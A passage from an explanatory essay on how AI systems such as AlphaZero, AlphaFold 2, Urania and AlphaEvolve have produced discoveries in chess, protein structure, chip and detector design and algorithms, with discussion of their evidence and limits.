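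The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then checked which set produced internal patterns that could reproduce each concept more accurately. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always did better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of concepts survived both filters. A concept that passed the novelty filter is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but a person may still have thought of it before.

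Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

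The combined score went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then put it on the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king, although the detour seems to achieve nothing. A few moves later White can give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move.

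People already knew each part of this plan, but using them together in this kind of position was unfamiliar. One grandmaster called another idea based on the same concept useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. But in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in its network, although it was never trained on human games.

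The grandmasters' results are promising but far from conclusive. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and note that the puzzles varied in difficulty. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped rule this out, but the study had none. It also didn't measure whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

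### When people keep what a machine has found

A discovery that only a few experts learn can disappear when they stop playing. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes three conditions for a machine's discovery to change how people solve problems over the long term. The discovery must be hard enough that people would rarely make it themselves, easy enough for them to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do.

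An experiment tested this with 1,155 participants and a simple game. Players made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed added or subtracted points, from −50 to +400. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the links worth 400. People tend to avoid immediate losses, so few were likely to try it. A machine-learning program could find it within minutes, by practising on 1,000 networks in the time a person took to play six.

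Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three players in the first generation were machines, and in the other half everyone was human. Players in each later generation saw how well the previous players had scored, chose one to learn from, and then played networks they had not seen before.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that started with machines, people in the next generation always learned it. Nine of these 15 populations still had it in the last generation, three generations after anyone could have learned directly from a machine. Between 30% and 50% of people in each of these generations described the strategy in writing, so many of them were doing more than copying moves. However, these populations'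 lead over the all-human ones shrank from about 405 points in the first generation to learn from machines to 229 in the last.

The experiment shows that such discoveries can last, but not how often they would. Brinkmann and colleagues had adjusted the task to meet their conditions. In pilot versions, people either found the simpler strategies on their own or failed to learn those that required long, exact sequences. In a computer simulation, machines no longer gave an advantage when learners chose at random whom to copy, so it mattered that people could see who was doing well.

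### What makes games easier than research

Go and chess meet the third condition unusually well because their rules are fixed and every game ends with a clear result. AlphaZero could play as many games as needed, and training could correct its wrong evaluations as soon as they led to losses. Researchers usually can't test a theory this reliably, and early evidence can favour the wrong one, as it did in Copernicus's time.

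Even with a perfect scorer, training can leave gaps. Superhuman Go programs have lost to odd play that would not fool an amateur, because their opponents steered them into positions that the programs badly misjudged. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the AlphaZero study, also cites evidence that deliberately altered positions may mislead AlphaZero. So the differences between programs and people that help programs find moves people miss can also make them miss things that people find obvious. An excellent record alone can't show whether a program's strange move is another move 37 or a blunder.

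The methods that produced better moves at Go might help to advance technology, though the moves themselves don't. Brinkmann and colleagues note that AlphaGo's success in reproducing expert intuition helped to inspire AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

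## Protein structure: a prediction people could not make by reasoning

Proteins do most of the work in living cells, and what a protein does depends heavily on its shape. Each protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a particular three-dimensional structure because its amino acids attract and repel one another, even when they are far apart along the chain. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA. But working out the shape from that order is the best-known part of the *protein folding problem*, and for about 50 years nobody could do it reliably.

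Researchers had to measure shapes instead, most often by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that measuring one structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers have measured about 130,000 different structures, covering less than 0.1% of proteins with known sequences.

### Too many shapes and too many forces

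A protein's amino acid sequence determines its shape, at least for many proteins. If an experimenter unfolds one of these proteins and then returns it to slightly salty water, it goes back to its original shape. The biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal (1969) saw a puzzle in this. He counted about 450 angles that can vary in a protein of 150 amino acids, which allow some $10^{300}$ possible shapes. As Heidenreich explains in notes on the paper, a protein could try at most $10^8$ of them in the seconds it takes to fold.

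Levinthal's own answer, which *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* describes, was that small local structures form quickly and guide the rest. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, used a simple model to show that a slight preference for the right local arrangements is enough. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, only one of them correct. With no preference, the whole chain is correct with probability $(1/3)^{100}$, or about 1 in $5 \times 10^{47}$. Now suppose each wrong position costs an extra $3kT$ of energy, where $kT$ is the typical energy of random thermal motion. Each amino acid is then correct with probability

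$$\frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-3}} \approx 0.91,$$

and all 100 are correct about one time in 13,000.

Proteins don't search at random, which explains how they can fold quickly but not what shape a given protein will end up with. Calculating the shape from physics was difficult mainly because too many variables interact. The calculation requires knowing all the preferences, and these depend on which other parts of the chain happen to be nearby. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) lists three reasons this approach failed: the simulations needed too much computation, a protein's stability depended on its surroundings, and nobody had an accurate enough model of the forces.

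Few stalled problems have as clear a public record of many serious attempts as protein structure prediction. In 1994 computational biologists started CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close to their measured positions, and assessors treated 90 as equivalent to an experiment. According to Hill and Stein, the winners' average scores rarely passed 40 up to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2, a completely different model, scored nearly 90 in 2020.

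### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

The program first searches databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the protein, meaning similar sequences from other organisms. It lines up the matches in a table, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position along the chain. It can also use a few measured structures of close relatives, if any exist.

The table contains indirect evidence about shape. For example, a positive charge at position 20 and a negative charge at position 85 might attract each other and hold two parts of the folded chain together. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 20 would push those parts apart, and the protein might stop working. A second mutation that reverses the charge at position 85 would restore the attraction. Over millions of years, the two positions will therefore tend to change together, and a biologist who sees this pattern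 across many species can guess that they touch. People came up with this idea, and *Starting at Go* recounts how researchers had begun to turn to such statistical methods by around 2010, as they saw that physics alone would not give them atomic accuracy.

AlphaFold 2 keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of positions, which represents how the two relate in space. Its neural network has 48 blocks in a row, and each block updates both tables, using each to correct the other. Many of these updates work on triangles. For any three positions $i$, $j$ and $k$, the distances in a real object must satisfy

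$$d_{ik} \le d_{ij} + d_{jk},$$

so if $i$ is close to $j$ and $j$ is close to $k$, then $i$ can't be far from $k$. The network revises its entry for each pair in light of the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to. A chain of 384 amino acids has more than 73,000 pairs, far more than anyone could keep consistent by hand.

The next part of the network converts the tables into a structure. It treats each amino acid as a separate piece, starts them all at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them. It doesn't force the chain to stay connected as they move, so every part of the structure can adjust at once. The program then feeds the result back through the whole network several times. Jumper and colleagues extracted the intermediate structures and found that one protein had its final shape after the first few blocks, while the network kept rearranging a difficult coronavirus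 protein almost to the end.

The program gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. On 10,795 protein chains whose structures experimenters measured after the training data ended, a chain's average score had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual accuracy of its predicted structure. This is an advantage over the Go programs, whose users can't easily tell a strange but brilliant move from a blunder.

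In the 2020 contest, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 predicted the position of the protein's backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold 2 did nearly as well outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer chains that had no close relative in the training data. The network takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a chain of 384 amino acids.

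### The experiments behind the prediction

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which made its own training data by playing against itself, AlphaFold 2 had to learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from the early 1970s. Jumper and colleagues put the number of different proteins in it at around 100,000, so at $100,000 each, the measurements would have cost about $10 billion. Training the network took about a week and a half.

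The team extended this data by having a trained version of the program predict shapes for about 350,000 sequences whose structures nobody had measured. They then trained a new version on the confident predictions and the measured structures together. This improved accuracy considerably, though the first version had learned from experiments. The program also relied on cheap DNA sequencing. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large collections of sequences, many of them from environmental samples such as soil and seawater, the average score on the contest proteins fell by 6.1 points.

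AI's success in predicting protein structure therefore depended on work people had already done. People measured the shapes, and journals made authors put them in a shared archive. People also noticed that touching positions change together, and they ran a contest that tested prediction methods fairly. They couldn't combine all this evidence to work out the shape of a new protein, and AI was much better at that last step. A field with the same kind of difficulty but no such archive would not be ready for a similar program, however good the network.

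### What it doesn't explain, and where it fails

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not the path the chain takes to reach it. In *Solution of Levinthal’s Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020) treat the speed of folding as a separate question that requires an account of the energy barriers along the way. The intermediate structures inside the network don't provide that account, because the network lets the chain break between one structure and the next. People can look at a predicted shape, check it against an experiment and reason about what the protein might do. But they still have no short rule for predicting the shape from the sequence. Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the network one at a time and found that many different parts contributed to its accuracy.

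The predictions are substantially less accurate when the program finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, because it then has little evolutionary evidence to use. They are also much less accurate for chains that get their shape mainly from contact with other kinds of chain. Even confident predictions can be wrong. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024), cited by Hill and Stein, compared about 100 predictions with experiments and estimated that some 10% of the amino acids placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position.

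Movement is probably the most important gap. Many proteins work by changing shape, for instance when they bind to a drug, a metal or another protein, but AlphaFold 2 typically gives one default shape. An experimenter can choose the conditions and see which shape the protein takes. Later systems are meant to fill part of this gap. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company DeepMind spun off in 2021, reports that its drug design engine, IsoDDE, is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of proteins bound to small molecules. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* points out that nobody outside the company has replicated these figures.

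### What became faster

Other researchers could use AlphaFold 2's predictions and build on its methods almost immediately. In July 2021 DeepMind released the program's code and 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later it expanded the public database to more than 200 million, nearly every protein then known. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* describes another group's network, which used related ideas and approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

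Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, and found that researchers kept measuring structures at nearly the same rate after AlphaFold came out. Researchers also didn't noticeably shift toward proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. They used the predictions to help with their measurements. An X-ray pattern is much easier to turn into a structure when researchers can start from a similar structure, which can be a predicted one. Among proteins with no detectable relative in the archive, the share that researchers solved this way rose from just under 50% to about 70%. By early 2024, AlphaFold supplied more than half of the starting structures that researchers reported for proteins without a close measured relative.

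The number of measurements didn't rise, which is odd if each one became easier. Researchers may have used the help to attempt harder proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that the share of new structures unlike any earlier one had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold 2 came out. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend, although that figure assumes the decline would otherwise have continued. Structures that cited AlphaFold also tended to come from poorer X-ray data, as one would expect if people were using it on difficult cases.

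*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study supported by Google DeepMind, followed individual researchers and laboratories before and after they first cited AlphaFold 2 or work that built on it. The study compared them with similar structural biologists who had cited neither, and reported these differences.

| Outcome | Researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Structures submitted | +45% | +27% |
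| First structures of a protein | +49% | +44% |
| Papers published | +2.5% | +5.1% |
| Citations received | +8.1% | +10.4% |
| Citations from patents | +23% | +34% |
| Citations from clinical articles | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The 45% increase seems hard to reconcile with a flat total. This may partly be because people who were about to measure more structures had the most reason to use AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their past work and showed that users of other new methods had no comparable increase, which makes it less likely that the result reflects researchers who are keen to adopt any new tool. But neither check rules out that plans to measure more structures led people to AlphaFold in particular, so I would not read the 45% as how much structural biology sped up.

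The patent figures need similar care because they are percentages of small numbers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found only 100 patents that cited a paper directly citing AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind (2025) has publicised their finding that research linked to AlphaFold 2 is twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but this holds for individual papers, not for researchers or laboratories. In Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding*, the institute behind the study called the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

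The best evidence of a wider effect comes from comparing proteins instead of people. When the predictions came out, about 8% of the proteins in a well-studied collection already had a measured structure, so the predictions added little for these but gave new information about the rest. Hill and Stein tracked research on 546,646 proteins in the collection from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers that only reported a structure. After 2021, research on the previously unmeasured proteins grew by 16 to 25% relative to the others, and the gap reached 35 to 40% by 2024. Some of this gap may come from researchers shifting their attention from measured proteins to unmeasured ones, so it doesn't show that biology as a whole sped up by that much.

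Hill and Stein give an example of such research. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years trying to learn how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, which nobody had connected with reproduction. The prediction led her team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a group that attaches to the egg protein. They still had to test the idea in laboratory experiments before publishing it in 2024.

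### Medicines

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does, so knowing the protein's shape can help chemists design one that fits. The standard example is HIV protease, an enzyme the virus needs to multiply. Researchers published its structure in 1989, chemists designed molecules to block it, and US regulators approved the first such drug, saquinavir, in 1995. Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, but this was quicker because regulators had shortened their procedures for AIDS drugs.

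Hill and Stein looked for an early sign of the same thing happening with AlphaFold's predictions. They counted published tests of whether candidate molecules act on particular proteins, and found no increase in the three years after the release for proteins whose structures hadn't been measured before. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies don't publish much of this work. But a plausible reason for the lack of an increase is that, for many of these proteins, nobody yet knows whether blocking them would treat anything, and finding out takes experiments in cells and animals. With HIV, researchers already knew that the virus needed the protease before they had its structure.

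Isomorphic Labs is the most direct attempt to develop medicines using AlphaFold's successors. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said it would have drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, as CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reported. By the middle of 2026 the company had not given any of its molecules to a person, according to The Pharma Letter. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding and positive preclinical results, but still described its first programmes as on their way to trials.

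Other companies are further along, but AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists no AI-discovered drug with full US approval as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, which regulators should decide on in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Two earlier AI candidates have failed in trials.

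AlphaFold may still lead to better drugs, since a drug whose design began in 2021 would not normally reach patients until the 2030s. But if a predicted structure removed two years from a twelve-year process, it would shorten the process by only a sixth. Predicted structures would help more if they also made drugs less likely to fail. On the tracker's figures, about 70% of drugs get through the first phase of trials, 33% of those get through the second and 25 to 30% of those get through the third, so only 6 or 7 in every 100 get through all three. But a better fit between drug and protein doesn't help if the protein has little to do with the disease.

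AlphaFold has made research on proteins faster and broader, but so far no medicine has clearly arrived sooner because of it. For most proteins with newly predicted structures, the delay now comes before clinical trials and manufacturing, in the slow work of finding out what the proteins do in the body.

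## Radio chips, detectors and algorithms designed by automated search

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape that a sequence of amino acids will take. Engineers usually have the reverse problem. They know how they want something to behave and have to find a structure that behaves that way. In *inverse design*, an engineer specifies the behaviour and a program searches for the structure.

Automated design by search is older than current AI. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas designed by an evolutionary program. The program made random changes to candidate antennas, simulated each one and kept the best. The result was a few short wires bent at odd angles. Since a fairly simple search can produce something this strange, a strange design that works is weak evidence that modern AI reasons differently from people. Since 2006, programs have become faster at scoring candidates and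 better at proposing them.

### Radio chips

Phones, car radars and satellite links contain chips that send and receive radio signals. Part of each chip is a pattern of metal that filters, splits or combines the signals. Engineers normally start with an arrangement of familiar shapes and adjust it. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, a paper from Princeton University, says they do this by slowly trying different dimensions, using improvised optimisation programs or relying on long experience. The Princeton engineer Kaushik Sengupta explains in Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* that designers put the elements together piece by piece so that the signal flows the way they want.

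This approach leaves almost every possible pattern untried. In a 2024 study in *Nature Communications*, Emir Ali Karahan, Sengupta and others at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras divided the surface into squares 20 micrometres wide, each with or without metal. A structure 300 micrometres across has 15 × 15 = 225 squares, so there are $2^{225}$, or about $5 \times 10^{67}$, patterns. Nobody can judge the squares one at a time, because each piece of metal affects the signals in the others.

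A conventional simulator can predict how a pattern will behave by calculating the electric and magnetic fields throughout it, but this is slow. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes a faster method. The researchers simulated a set of patterns and trained a neural network on the results, so that it could predict a new pattern's behaviour directly from a picture. They then generated 4,000 random patterns, used the network to predict how each would behave, and selected those closest to what they wanted. They made random changes to these to produce another 4,000 patterns, and repeated the process. The designs came from a search much like the one behind NASA's antenna, with the neural network used only to score them.

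This method took about 6 minutes to design a 300-micrometre structure, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. That is about 5,000 times as fast, though the 6 minutes presumably excludes the simulations needed to train the network. The researchers had a handful of the designs made, and these performed about as well as the network had predicted. Uday Khankhoje, one of the researchers, said the designs "ran counter to the usual rules of thumb and human intuition".

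Accounts differ on how the Princeton group's chips compare with the best human designs. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* summarises a 2026 article in which Sengupta says that his group's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You reports more cautiously that the layouts matched experienced engineers' designs and sometimes beat them. The newer system uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce a structure ready for manufacture instead of evolving a pattern step by step.

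Other groups have taken up the approach, so it qualifies as a new research route:

- Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Deep-Learning-Based Design of High-Efficiency Class F Power Amplifiers*, combined the same kind of network with an evolutionary search to design amplifiers.
- *Alpha-RF* (2026) describes a network that predicts a radio filter's behaviour in under 100 milliseconds, compared with 4 minutes for a full simulation. On six sets of requirements, its designs were comparable to or better than those of experienced engineers.
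- Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion*, extended inverse design to components with several layers of metal.

Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a grant of nearly $10 million to automate the design of radio chips. Most published results are for prototypes and separate components, which a phone maker would still have to manufacture reliably in large numbers.

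### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as the collision of two black holes. The LIGO observatory detects them by splitting a laser beam and sending it along two arms at right angles, each 4 km long. Mirrors send the light back to recombine. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms very slightly, which changes how the beams recombine. Physicists have improved this layout by adding mirrors and reducing noise, but Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* estimates that in 60 years they have explored only about ten fundamentally different layouts.

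In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) calculate that ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts. Each layout also has settings, such as how reflective each mirror is and how far apart the parts are. Programs are good at adjusting settings in small steps, but they can't change the layout this way, because a mirror is either there or not.

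Krenn and colleagues got around this with a single adjustable layout that contains a vast number of others as special cases. It is a square grid of cells, each with four mirrors around either a beam splitter or a device that routes light differently depending on its direction. Light enters the grid from three sides, and a detector sits on the fourth. Making a mirror as transparent as possible effectively removes it, so a program can turn one layout into another by gradually changing numbers such as the mirrors' transparency. A 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 of these numbers, and a 5 × 5 grid up to 463.

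The search program, Urania, starts with thousands of mostly random settings and improves many of them at once. It calculates each detector's sensitivity with Finesse, a standard physics simulator, and penalizes designs that would put too much laser power through the optics. It returns more often to the better designs and removes parts that make no difference. The whole search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor. Progress came in sudden jumps, when the program found a new strategy and then refined it.

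Krenn and colleagues compared Urania's designs with a human one, Voyager, a proposed upgrade to LIGO. They first re-tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target, so that a Urania design could beat it only by having a better layout. More than 50 of Urania's designs beat it. The table gives the largest gain in sensitivity in each range.

| Target | Frequencies | Gain over original Voyager | Gain over re-tuned Voyager |
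|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detector | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Mergers of the earliest black holes | 10–30 Hz | 9.5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0-fold | 4.0-fold |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0-fold | 5.3-fold |

Re-tuning accounts for much of the improvement over the original Voyager, especially at low frequencies, but the gain from the new layouts is still large. A detector that is $k$ times as sensitive can detect sources $k$ times as far away, so it covers $k^3$ times the volume of space. The best design for neutron-star mergers was 4.1 times as sensitive on average, so it could observe the aftermath of about 69 times as many mergers.

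These are all predictions. Krenn and colleagues think most of the designs would not need extreme changes to LIGO's buildings and vacuum tubes. But *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* mentions only a few as possible upgrades, and those would need successful tests first.

The researchers then tried to understand the best designs by simplifying them and identifying what each part did. Most of the designs they investigated feed laser light into the arms from the side instead of splitting one beam at the corner. This gives the same response to a gravitational wave as LIGO's layout, but the general-purpose design needs only two 36-watt lasers, compared with Voyager's single 152-watt laser. The arrangement resembles one that the physicist Ronald Drever had proposed decades earlier, but which had not become the basis of a detector.

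The supernova design departs further from earlier work. It includes two 10-gram mirrors, light enough for the laser to push. Their movement amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little quantum noise. Physicists already knew of this effect, called an "optical spring", and Krenn and colleagues describe the design as a new generalisation of it.

The neutron-star design was the hardest of the three to understand. The researchers gave up half its sensitivity to get a version simple enough to explain. If that loss applies across the whole range, the simpler version could observe only about 9 times as many mergers as Voyager, instead of 69 times as many, so the part they couldn't explain would account for most of the gain. They have studied only some of the collection in detail. When the study appeared in *Physical Review X* in April 2025, Micah Hanks, the editor of The Debrief,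 wrote that many of the tricks in the designs were still baffling.

### AlphaEvolve and the value of one multiplication

A program can also search for other programs. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, needs its user to supply a description of the problem, a simple program to start from, and an evaluator that can score any attempt. A language model reads some of the better programs found so far and proposes changes. AlphaEvolve then runs the new programs, scores them and keeps the best. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that techniques such as keeping several separate populations of programs help maintain variety. Without variety, the search could get stuck improving one early success.

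A language model can propose changes to a program that make sense, whereas random changes usually break it. This is the main advance over the search used to design NASA's antenna.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Computers multiply them constantly, especially when training neural networks. The usual way of multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of individual numbers, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that takes 7. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes $7^2 = 49$ multiplications instead of the usual 64. AlphaEvolve found a method for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48.

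One multiplication in 49 is a saving of only 2%, but it compounds. Someone multiplying two large matrices can cut each into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and treat every block as if it were a single number. Each of the 48 multiplications is then a smaller matrix multiplication, to which the same method applies. If the matrices have $n = 4^k$ rows and columns, the total falls from $49^k$ to $48^k$, or in terms of $n$,

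$$n^{\log_4 49} \approx n^{2.807} \quad\text{to}\quad n^{\log_4 48} \approx n^{2.792}.$$

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, $k = 6$, and the saving is $1 - (48/49)^6$, or about 12%.

In practice the saving will probably shrink or disappear, because methods like this need extra additions and data movement, and many applications don't use complex numbers. The result matters more as evidence of what automated search can do. Strassen's method was famous and mathematicians had good reason to improve on it, yet for 56 years nobody found a method for complex matrices that used fewer than 49 multiplications and could be applied recursively.

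AlphaEvolve saved Google more computing time on routine problems. Its developers, Novikov and colleagues (2025), reported that a rule it wrote for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also made one operation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. These are the company's own figures, but Google was already using the results. The scheduling rule is also short enough for an engineer to read, unlike the pattern on a radio chip.

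In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner tested how often such a system succeeds, which headline results don't show. They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known solution on most of them and improved on it in several. In some cases it also generalized solutions for particular sizes into a formula that worked for every size.

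AlphaEvolve can therefore reproduce much expert work, and sometimes improve on it, without a method designed for each problem. But a program could score attempts at these problems, which included arranging points to make some quantity as large as possible. For many stalled problems, there is nothing to score until someone has a proof. A better arrangement may also improve a bound without settling the underlying question.

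It is easy to underestimate how much human work automated search requires. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and scores that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. They often didn't know exactly what to ask for until they had seen some results.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes other researchers' open-source version of the method, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. This is some evidence that the method's success did not depend on one company's model.

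### From prototypes to products

By late 2026, language models were also changing the designs of commercial chips. OpenAI reports that its models proposed changes to Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. The changes reduced the area of the standard circuit cells by about 13% in one main unit and 10% in another, and they worked in the manufactured chip. OpenAI also claims improvements of up to 14% in a measure of power, performance and area for a flagship AMD graphics processor. It says this is equivalent to a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of these changes in a design sent for manufacture.

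OpenAI has an interest in making these numbers look good, and the best of them are probably not typical of a whole chip. A 13% reduction in area lets a chipmaker fit about 15% more circuits in the same space. By a rough comparison with Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, Jalapeño's 13% reduction equals just under five months of progress and its 10% reduction equals under four. This would be useful to an industry in which each doubling has needed more researchers than the last, but the gain would happen only once unless the models keep finding savings of this size in later designs.

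Smaller models may be enough for some of this work. Infobae's *Científicos del MIT desarrollan un modelo de IA que puede diseñar chips* (2026) describes SLIC, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology system for designing analog circuits, which handle signals from the physical world. Engineers usually start with an intuitive guess and adjust it. SLIC's model learns from a larger model's examples, then practises by proposing values for a circuit, simulating it and adjusting the values. In tests, it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra. It can run on a laptop, so chipmakers could train it on confidential designs without sending them to another company.

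### When the score is wrong

Krenn and colleagues give three conditions for this kind of discovery: a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear definition of what counts as better. The need for a reliable simulator is easy to overlook because a search can appear to succeed without one.

The researchers using Urania, for example, calculated each detector's sensitivity at 100 frequencies. When they used fewer, the program found designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies but would have been useless in between. In the test on 67 problems, when an evaluator checked a condition only at certain points, AlphaEvolve sometimes found a "solution" that satisfied the condition at those points but violated it elsewhere.

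A simulator can also leave out a relevant physical effect. The main comparison with Voyager didn't include thermal noise, the tiny random movement of warm mirror coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated it for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short spaces between mirrors. They raised the minimum length from 10 cm to 5 m and optimised again, which reduced the noise. Even so, the general-purpose design needs better mirror coatings to achieve its full improvement at low frequencies.

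A simple model shows why searching makes such errors worse. Suppose the true quality of designs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_q$, and the simulator adds an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If a design's predicted score is $s$ above average, its true quality will on average be only

$$s \cdot \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

above average. When the errors are half as large as the real differences, the chosen design delivers 80% of its predicted advantage. When they are equally large, it delivers half. A longer search finds a design with a higher $s$, which increases both the true quality and the size of the disappointment. Real simulators may do worse than this, because their errors are likely to be largest for unusual designs, where nobody has checked them.

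The best protection is a test that doesn't share the simulator's errors. The Princeton group had some of its radio chips manufactured and then measured them. OpenAI's model used standard engineering software to verify that each rewritten circuit still did the same thing. Anyone can confirm that the 48-multiplication method gives the right answer by working through the algebra, without a simulator.

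Detectors several kilometres long are much harder to test. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to stand in for the simulator Finesse. They used the network to find promising designs quickly, checked them with Finesse, and retrained the network on the results. This check reveals the network's errors, but not errors caused by anything missing from Finesse.

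### Using a design without an explanation

The lack of an explanation means something different in each case. Physicists know the equations that govern a radio chip, and a simulator can show the fields at every point, but nobody has a short explanation of why this pattern works when most similar ones don't. The matrix method has a complete proof, but checking it line by line doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough or whether 47 would be. The detector designs are easier to explain because engineers can remove a mirror in simulation and see what changes.

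The value of an explanation depends partly on how hard the design is to test. A radio engineer who can make a prototype and measure it may not need to know why the pattern works. If the requirements change, another search takes minutes. An explanation would still help engineers find the cause when a chip fails in conditions they hadn't tested. They might also learn something from it that they could use in a different chip, as the grandmasters learned from some of AlphaZero's moves.

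Nobody can build 50 full-size detectors and keep the best. Before paying for one, funders would want to know which parts the improvement depends on and what might go wrong once it was built. So some of Urania's best designs may stay unbuilt until physicists can explain them, even if the simulations are all accurate.

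## Searching for hypotheses that scientists are unlikely to propose

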